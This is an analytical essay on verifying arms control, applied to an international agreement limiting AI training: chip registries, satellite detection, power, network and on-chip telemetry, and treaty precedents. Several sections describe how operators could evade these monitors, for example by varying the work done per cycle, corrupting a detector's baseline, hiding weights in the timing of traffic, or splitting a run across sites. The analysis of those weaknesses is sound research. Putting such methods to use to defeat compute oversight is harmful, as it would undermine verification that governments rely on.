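South Africa also disarmed in secret, but inspectors were eventually largely satisfied. In 1990 and 1991 it took apart six finished nuclear bombs and a partly built seventh, then melted down the highly enriched uranium. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, it listed the uranium but did not say that the material had come from bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993 and invited inspectors to go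 wherever they wanted.

IAEA inspectors used operating records going back to the 1970s to calculate how much highly enriched uranium South Africa's pilot enrichment plant could have made, then compared the result with the uranium the country had presented. The figures did not match at first. Muti and colleagues note that such inconsistencies are normal at old plants, and that baseline knowledge of a state's capabilities helps inspectors distinguish them from signs of hidden activity. After further work, the IAEA judged the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have produced. The inspectors also reviewed the dismantling records and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. South Africa had shredded the bomb designs, but its nuclear material accounts survived.

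Few countries would be as easy to check as South Africa, which had one plant that made weapons-grade uranium and only enough of the material for a handful of bombs. An error of a few per cent in accounting for the uranium therefore amounted to less than one bomb. The government also wanted people to believe it. The United States or Russia would be much harder to check, because the same percentage error would amount to hundreds of weapons or more.

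### Syria: a complete destruction of an incomplete list

In August 2013 a nerve agent attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month to avoid American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried the chemicals away in 2014, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the convention. Its report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries destroyed everything that left Syria and that Syria destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared.

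The same report describes the declaration as still neither accurate nor complete. Inspectors had raised 26 issues with it since 2014, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Verification had partly worked, since inspectors saw from the start that the figures were inconsistent. But while Bashar al-Assad was in power, they could not get the access and answers they needed to find out why.

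Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 locations and found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

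The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. The next steps show the whole procedure on a small scale. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described them to the Security Council in September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In June, Syria added to its declaration a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW's governing council approved a verification plan in July. In August, inspectors checked the stored items against the new declaration and then watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

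The destruction of these bombs was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. The bombs were empty, so destroying them did not help settle the question of missing agents. In early November, inspectors found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

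Verification remains difficult even with Syria's cooperation. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 documents, but its foreign minister said that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed others, and that landmines and damaged sites slow the work (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, October). The OPCW (2026) has begun a complete inventory of the programme, which amounts to a new baseline. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the organisation, told Arms Control Today that he doubts a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

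### Counting the world's AI chips

An AI agreement that relied on controlling chips would need its own baseline count. In Scher and Thiergart's outline, countries would report where their AI chips are, inspectors would visit and check a random sample, and a registry would record each chip's owner and location. They expect this to be difficult at first, because millions of chips already exist and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

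Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, offer a way to see where such a system could fail. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and they divide the job into three tasks:

- preventing violations at facilities that inspectors already monitor
- making sure that all new chips go to monitored facilities
- finding existing chips that are still hidden.

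If every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored facility, nobody can add to a hidden stock. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joins. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today because there are few chipmakers. For example, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. As a last resort, governments could halt chip production.

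This is an advantage over chemical weapons, which a state can make again in a modest plant. But the search at entry has to succeed, because any chips that inspectors miss remain available to whoever hid them. The argument also holds only if nobody diverts new chips on the way from the factory. The paper examines only whether controls are technically feasible and leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

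#### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by Epoch AI, which puts the number of advanced AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

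Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only about 15 per cent of the chips, although Epoch did not try to find smaller sites. An inspectorate with legal powers could demand addresses from the owners, so the million chips with no known owner would be the harder problem.

Factory records could give inspectors a total to compare with the declarations, as the enrichment plant's records did in South Africa. But a 1 per cent error in a total of 20.2 million chips would be 202,000 chips. If each ran at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier, together they would pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours.

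#### Why detection fails as the limit falls

Inspectors could also look for the buildings. Satellites are good at finding sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need. A site of that size usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

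The table applies this to different limits on training. It assumes that a cheat would accept a run of about 290 days and that each chip works at the speed assumed above.

| Training limit (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
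| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a compute limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites should find a site capable of training above the highest limit, but the hardware needed to exceed the lowest, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would fit in a shipping container.

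Other methods of detection also get weaker as sites shrink. A small site employs fewer people who might talk, leaves fewer permits and sales records, and has many more lookalikes. According to estimates cited in the paper, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the container in the last row.

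The problem gets worse over time if the parties lower the limit to keep up with better algorithms. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the smallest site that could break it would shrink from a conspicuous building to the container. Monitoring known chips does not have this problem, because inspectors watch each chip whatever the limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

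All these estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. A government could put its chips inside an existing factory or underground, or split a run across several small sites. The paper cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

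These limits strengthen the case for joining early. If an agreement starts when there are fewer chips and can safely set a higher limit, a smaller share of the world's computing power can escape the count and still do harm.

### Destroying chips, moving them and deleting weights

Destroying AI chips could follow the START pattern closely. Inspectors would record serial numbers, seal the chips in containers, watch a machine shred them and weigh the fragments. They would also need to test the chips first, or the owner could hand over broken ones and keep those that work. The transparency–security trade-off should be mild. A chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so inspectors would learn little about how the owner had used it. The main uncertainty would be whether the list of chips was complete.

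Moving chips to a few monitored sites is almost as easy to observe. Inspectors can count the chips as they leave and as they arrive, and the owners can keep using them remotely. Scher and Thiergart favour centralisation because it leaves fewer places to guard. But the chips still work, and if the site is in the owner's country, the government can expel the inspectors and have the chips back in use the same day. This one-time act therefore achieves little unless inspectors stay to monitor how the owner uses the chips. Putting the site in another country would make the move harder to reverse, but few governments would trust a rival to host their computing power.

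Deleting model weights is the hardest of these acts to verify because other copies could be hidden. Inspectors could confirm that a file contains a particular model by running it, then watch technicians overwrite or shred the disks. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. No factory record shows how many copies exist, and copying a file uses up no material that an inspector could measure. This makes the weights harder to account for than Iraq's anthrax, which left traces in the soil.

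Watching the deletion would be better evidence that no copy remained if inspectors had guarded the weights from the start. A developer could train the model in a facility whose outgoing connections were too slow to carry the full file, while inspectors checked everything people took out of the building. Deletion would then complete an unbroken chain of custody. Nobody can reconstruct such a chain for models that already exist. Destroying chips would only partly limit what a state could do with a secret copy, since about 25 H100s have enough memory to hold a model of that size.

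## Verifying a continuing restraint

Inspectors can stop watching AI chips once a party has shredded them, but they have to keep checking compliance with a ban on large training runs, and the errors in their checks add up.

Repetition helps to catch a breach that continues for some time. If monitors have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden activity in any one period, their chance of detecting it at least once in ten periods is

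1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89 per cent. This assumes that each period offers a fresh chance. If analysts mistake a hidden data centre for a warehouse in the first week, they will probably make the same mistake in the tenth.

False alarms add up in the same way. Even if a system wrongly reports a breach in only 1 per cent of weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years (260 weeks) is 1 − 0.99²⁶⁰, or 93 per cent, and the expected number is 2.6. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance of a real breach during those five years, that it would last ten weeks, and that monitors would have a 20 per cent chance of noticing it each week. The expected number of true alarms is then only 0.2, so about 93 per cent of all alarms would be false.

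The parties could choose to act only when two independent systems raise an alarm in the same week. That would cut the chance of a false alarm over five years from 93 per cent to about 3 per cent, but it would also cut the chance of catching a ten-week breach from 89 per cent to 34 per cent. They could instead investigate each alarm before acting, but they may not have enough time.

### Detecting a breach in time

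Detection is timely only if the other parties can notice a breach, confirm it and act in less than the breakout time.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. If monitors have a 20 per cent chance of noticing the run at each weekly check, and other governments need two weeks to confirm the breach and stop it, only the first two checks leave enough time to act. The chance of stopping the run is therefore 36 per cent. With 100 chips, the run would take about 290 days, and at the same weekly chance of detection, governments could almost certainly stop it.

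Little can be stopped once the training run is over, because no inspector can confirm that the government has not kept a copy of the weights. Mark Daley, a Canadian AI researcher, argues that discovering a run at this stage "provides information, not a warning". In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he therefore calls for monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated penalties, from closer inspection to a loss of market access.

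### What monitoring gives away

More access would often make detection faster and surer, but the transparency–security trade-off limits how much access a state can safely give. Coe and Vaynman include this trade-off in their model. Their compliance condition sets a minimum chance of detection, and a second condition sets a maximum. Let M(τ) be what the monitoring state could expect if it used what it had learned from inspections to attack the other side or win an arms race against it. A deal with inspections can hold only if

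1 + δM(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future. The left side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal. The monitoring state could exploit what it had learned, and the other could shut the inspectors out and arm openly. The 1 is the current period, which they have already divided. If these options are together worth more than everything in dispute, no division can satisfy both sides.

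With the values used earlier (δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, V = 6 and W = 12), a deal requires M to be no higher than about 13.5 and the chance of detection to be at least 0.44. Suppose that satellites and spies alone give a detection chance of 0.2, and that M, the monitoring state's expected payoff from a conflict, is then 12.5. If every extra 0.1 of detection from inspections raises M by 0.2, M reaches its limit at a detection chance of 0.70, so a deal is possible with a detection chance between 0.44 and 0.70. If every extra 0.1 raises M by 0.5, M reaches its limit at 0.40, so inspections cannot bring detection up to 0.44 without pushing M too high.

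Between the world wars, governments often wanted to hide their own weakness from inspectors. France wanted inspections of armies and air forces to be sure that Germany remained weaker. Such inspections were feasible, because the Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France believed that the supervision had worked. But Britain refused to be inspected. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far some British stocks of war material had fallen. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how little Britain had to fight with. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

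A 1951 CIA report described the same problem in disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. More thorough inspections would let the Soviets hide less but would also expose more American secrets. The report recommended limiting inspections, even though only inspections could assure Soviet compliance.

The INF negotiations show how the two sides could ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later asked for access to a single Soviet production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. American officials accepted the narrower inspections knowing they would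 miss some violations.

Other scholars think domestic politics is the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have a strong case only because inspections thorough enough to satisfy them would be too dangerous to accept. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a government that refuses inspections can cite security whatever its real motive.

### Distinguishability and integration

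The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe technologies by two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and *integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need more access when distinguishability is low, and access exposes more secrets when integration is high. The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expect from each combination, with examples from their data.

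| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible if monitoring stays at a distance: warships |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons since 1970 |

They tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five fell in the dead zone, and the only arms control agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in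 1984 that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about American space systems.

The study also offers a second explanation for the success of missile limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had also changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. The two explanations are compatible, and Jane Vaynman co-wrote both studies. The second implies that states can sometimes make a limit easier to verify by changing the technology being limited instead of the sensors. For AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run trained models but cannot train new ones.

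With today's chips, AI training is close to the dead zone. A large data centre is easy to see, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. The same building may also support commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Daley considers AI computing harder to monitor than missile silos but easier than biotechnology.

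### Three inspections or seven

Even when both sides accept inspections, they may disagree about how many are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

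Neither number came from seismology. Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year (an invented figure), one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If the cheating continued for ten years, the chances of finding at least one test would rise to 46 and 78 per cent. Better seismographs could reduce the number of ambiguous tremors, but negotiators would still have to judge whether a 46 per cent chance of exposure was enough to deter Moscow, and whether four more visits a year were worth the risk of spying.

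Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who argues that governments decide what counts as adequate verification through politics. Opponents of the test ban pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity. This could work, but how well depended on the geology, the construction and what other evidence the work would leave behind. Opponents assumed that these conditions would favour a cheating state, while supporters stressed how difficult the method was and how much a state would lose if caught.

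Negotiators of an agreement on AI training would similarly have to decide how large a secret run the monitors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill an agreement by demanding perfect verification.

### Who does the inspecting

Past treaties give some idea of what states have been willing to accept. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* In bilateral treaties, the parties used their own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases and inspectors from an international organisation in 4.9 per cent. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation in 47.4 per cent of cases. These organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit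 data, eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties.

The analysis counts what treaties provided for and does not measure whether those provisions worked. Several of the bilateral treaties were between the same two countries, so they are not independent examples. The analysis is also only a short blog post from a two-day research event in April 2026. It supports the modest conclusion that agreements with many members usually need a shared inspectorate, because hundreds of pairs of states can't easily inspect one another.

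The three researchers propose an organisation for AI that would continuously monitor data such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. Some inspections would start automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. But automatic inspections would make false alarms more expensive. If 1,000 sites each had a 1 per cent weekly false-alarm rate, inspectors would make an average of ten unnecessary visits a week.

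Recruiting inspectors would be difficult too. International arms inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also need frequent revision because AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months. By comparison, the 1997 procedures for chemical weapons still largely work.

### Methods for monitoring AI training

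*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to monitor the large-scale use of AI chips: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These methods have to show that operators describe their work truthfully, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Many of the methods can address only the first two requirements.

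#### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors need access to the building and a list of its chips. They can count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use on-site inspectors. One of the seven, by Harack and colleagues (2025), would combine inspectors and cameras with measurements inside and outside the chips.

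Inspectors and cameras can prove where the chips are but not what they are calculating, so an operator could run a forbidden program on chips that never leave their racks. If nobody can establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator can switch them off while inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort. It works because it turns a limit on one use of the chips into a ban on all uses, which is much easier to check, but the operator also loses the permitted uses.

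#### Power measurements

A power meter outside the operator's control can give some evidence of what the chips are doing. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between heavy calculation, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Inference* (running a trained model to answer requests) doesn't have this steady cycle.

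Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a program that tracks this rhythm in a whole data centre's power supply, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs only a fairly simple meter that takes two readings a second.

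Of the eight methods tested for hiding training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the program, concealing training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, the variation also increased the computation needed to get the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. With that increase, a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, which would give other governments more time to stop it.

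The full-day test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If that rate applied independently to each day, a single site would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. The simulations used artificial power data. Other kinds of work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

Meters on individual chips give more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe on an Nvidia H200 chip to record 930 genuine and 680 deliberately disguised samples, each five seconds long. A program that learned from such recordings could distinguish AI training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. But its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for one disguise that was not among its examples, until the researchers added a second test.

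Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 GPU drew while idle and during permitted inference. He then had a program flag anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. When he hid 188 short episodes of training among permitted inference, the program caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

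At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Monitors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many at once. But Kimpson tested only one chip running a small model, and did not test the detector against an operator that adapts its methods to it.

A more serious weakness is that an operator can corrupt the initial recording. Kimpson set the alarm level using about 28 minutes of permitted work. When he mixed in a minute and a half of training, the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether, with no sign that anything was wrong. Testing it with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem, because it still flagged almost all of that. Inspectors would therefore need to know exactly what the chip was doing during the recording.

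#### Network measurements

A network tap records or fingerprints the data that passes through a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. Their proposal builds partly on Harack and colleagues' "digital perimeters", which would record a cluster's traffic.

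For each piece of data, the device computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must provide the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

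The taps are meant to stop a secretly trained model from leaving the data centre, so that other governments have a chance to respond before copies spread. They cannot stop someone from training the model there. The operator might try to hide the weights in the timing or formatting of permitted traffic, so the device also rewrites those details. Sending out the two-terabyte model described earlier would take 63 years through a hidden channel carrying a thousand bytes a second, but only 23 days at a million bytes a second. The taps would also be useless if someone could carry a disk out of the building.

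The device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Networks can also restrict training directly. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry text for users but not the much larger amounts of data that chips normally exchange when training a model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes. The restriction would weaken if researchers found ways to train with less communication.

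#### Reporting built into the chip

Chips could keep records of which programs and models they run. Of the six methods, this could reveal the most about what the chips are doing. A chip could also help to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server.

Some necessary security features are already common, and every recent Nvidia GPU can report basic information such as power use, temperature and memory activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, to detect training without slowing the chip. Kimpson and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.2 per cent, which fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest cases when an operator disguised the work.

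The main problem is that the operator has physical possession of the chip. Someone who extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its reports could forge those reports, including the ones that give its location. A manufacturer could also build in a hidden flaw, which neither side could repair once the chip was in use. Baker and colleagues think that governments may have to replace insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a separate secure processor to existing chips, and estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

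#### Rerunning declared work

An operator could also keep detailed records of its work and let inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts. If the results match, the operator probably did the work it declared. Inspectors would then add up the chip time this work required and compare it with the total available to see whether enough time remained for a forbidden run.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year. At the speed assumed earlier, a gap of 1 per cent would allow a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator might create such a gap by claiming that permitted work had run less efficiently than it had, or by inventing records that pass a partial check. Power readings could help expose the first method if researchers learned to predict how much power each kind of work should use.

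The repeated work would have to run on computers that both sides trust, since it could reveal the operator's models and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Repeating an AI calculation also does not always give exactly the same result, so inspectors need a way to tell harmless differences from false records.

#### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal breaches that no sensor in a declared data centre would detect, such as a hidden site. Governments can already interview staff, protect whistleblowers and spy on each other. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available, but cannot say how effective they would be. That depends on how many people know about a breach, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

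Human sources may also come forward too late. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but he defected fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. An AI training run may last only a month, so it could finish before anyone reports it.

#### Combining methods

Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six methods, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that together they would provide several backups. If each independently caught half of all breaches, fewer than 2 per cent would escape all six. But network taps and power sensors work only where inspectors have installed them. If only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could detect breaches at a secret site, 12.5 per cent would escape at the same detection rate. These three methods are also not fully independent, since a government that can frighten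 its engineers out of reporting breaches may also frighten them into lying in interviews.

Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, concludes that operators could probably evade the methods based on chips and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the technical methods need years of work, but they remain hopeful because physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Physical access also reveals more secrets, so an agreement that starts soon would face a more severe trade-off between verification and secrecy than one that waited for better tools.

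### When training changes

Even reliable monitors could miss a large training run if an operator divided it among several data centres, each with about 5,000 chips. Every site might appear to stay under the limit, so inspectors would have to add up related work across sites, companies and countries. Showing that the pieces belonged to one run would be the larger challenge. Slow connections between data centres would make such a run harder, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres as distributed training methods improve.

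If the parties keep lowering the limit to offset more efficient algorithms, they will have to monitor more operators and require more precise accounts from them. If they cut the limit each year to a third of its previous level, the share of chip time that inspectors can leave unexplained shrinks at the same rate.

Capability added at run time is harder still to control. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by spending more computation on reasoning through a question. Monitors that look for training would treat this as permitted inference. To limit it, inspectors would need to know how much computation each model used for each task, and perhaps what the task was. This information is closer to the secrets companies and governments want to protect. Inspectors would also have to account for every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the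 weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring it closely.

Daley still defends monitoring training runs in the near term, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of power, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He regards this monitoring as an early warning of new capabilities and expects that inspectors will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

### Why better monitoring may not help

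It seems natural to expect that better monitoring would make an agreement easier. Daley argues that it can do the opposite. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even if both want such warnings, he thinks a cycle could develop:

1. A government fears what its rival could learn from monitoring data, so it restricts access.
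2. The restrictions leave the rival less certain that the government is complying.
3. The rival's domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the original fear.

Better analysis can speed up this cycle. A program that finds hidden training in power data might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could expand its computing power. A government must also consider what its rival could learn from the stored data in ten years with better programs. This concern is realistic, since *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites earlier research that used a GPU's magnetic emissions to infer the structure of a neural network.

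Coe and Vaynman's model shows when Daley's argument would hold. Better monitoring narrows the room for agreement only if it exposes secrets faster than it improves detection. In the earlier example, a deal became impossible when each improvement in detection gave the monitoring state too much of an advantage in a conflict. But if better satellites raised the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5 without revealing anything else of military use, the parties could do without inspections. The INF Treaty's factory sensor also shows that technology can reduce how much information inspectors need.

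Daley's main remedy is *filterability*, which means designing a monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. A technical body would test what the system reveals, including when someone repeats a query many times or combines the answers with other data. The inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose partly have this property, because the operator can observe every hash sent to the inspectors. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether a complete system could achieve filterability against a determined state, and such a system could not restrict what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

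He also proposes that the parties test claims about evasion together, with agreed assumptions and independent replication, so that opponents cannot raise the standard whenever an agreement is close. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI changes too quickly for a programme that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that governments, AI companies and chipmakers could begin separately, before formal negotiations.

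## Treaties that combined acts with restraints

Most arms control agreements require the parties to destroy some things and refrain from others, so inspectors usually have to verify both. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the INF Treaty of 1987 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015 all combined the two kinds of duty, and all three have ended. Their histories show which duties the parties abandoned first and how much the completed acts still mattered afterwards.

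### The Washington Naval Treaty

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time. Some of the 66 were old and others were still under construction. In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty that spared a few of the ships but otherwise kept close to Hughes's plan.

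Once the treaty took effect, each country had six months to make its condemned ships unable to fight, which included removing their guns, ammunition and aiming equipment, and 18 months to sink them, break them up or convert them permanently into targets. The US Navy used its unfinished battleship *Washington* for weapons tests and sank it with gunfire in November 1924.

The parties bargained hard over which ships to scrap. Japan refused to give up the new battleship *Mutsu*, so the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two new ones. The treaty also let the parties convert some of the ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers. Two of the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, began as capital ships that Japan would otherwise have had to scrap.

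The restraints were a ten-year pause in building capital ships, with a few exceptions, and a permanent ceiling on the total tonnage of capital ships in each fleet. The United States and Britain were allowed 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The Americans, British and Japanese also promised not to fortify many of their Pacific islands any further, which made it easier for Japan to accept its lower ceiling. In 1930 a treaty signed in London extended the pause to the end of 1936 and limited smaller warships.

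The Washington Naval Treaty did not provide for inspections. Governments sent each other the dimensions and building dates of new ships, and otherwise relied on naval attachés, spies and the press. This was enough to count battleships, but not to determine whether cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons each. Japan and Italy both built heavier ones. Britain learned only by chance that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the limit, when she needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936 and the dockyard staff noticed.

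The treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because of these violations. Many Japanese naval officers had resented Japan's lower ceiling from the start, and by 1934 they had won the argument in Tokyo. Japan asked for equality, failed to get it, and on 29 December 1934 gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Under the treaty's terms, one country's notice ended it for everyone, so all the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936, and Britain laid down two new battleships the next day.

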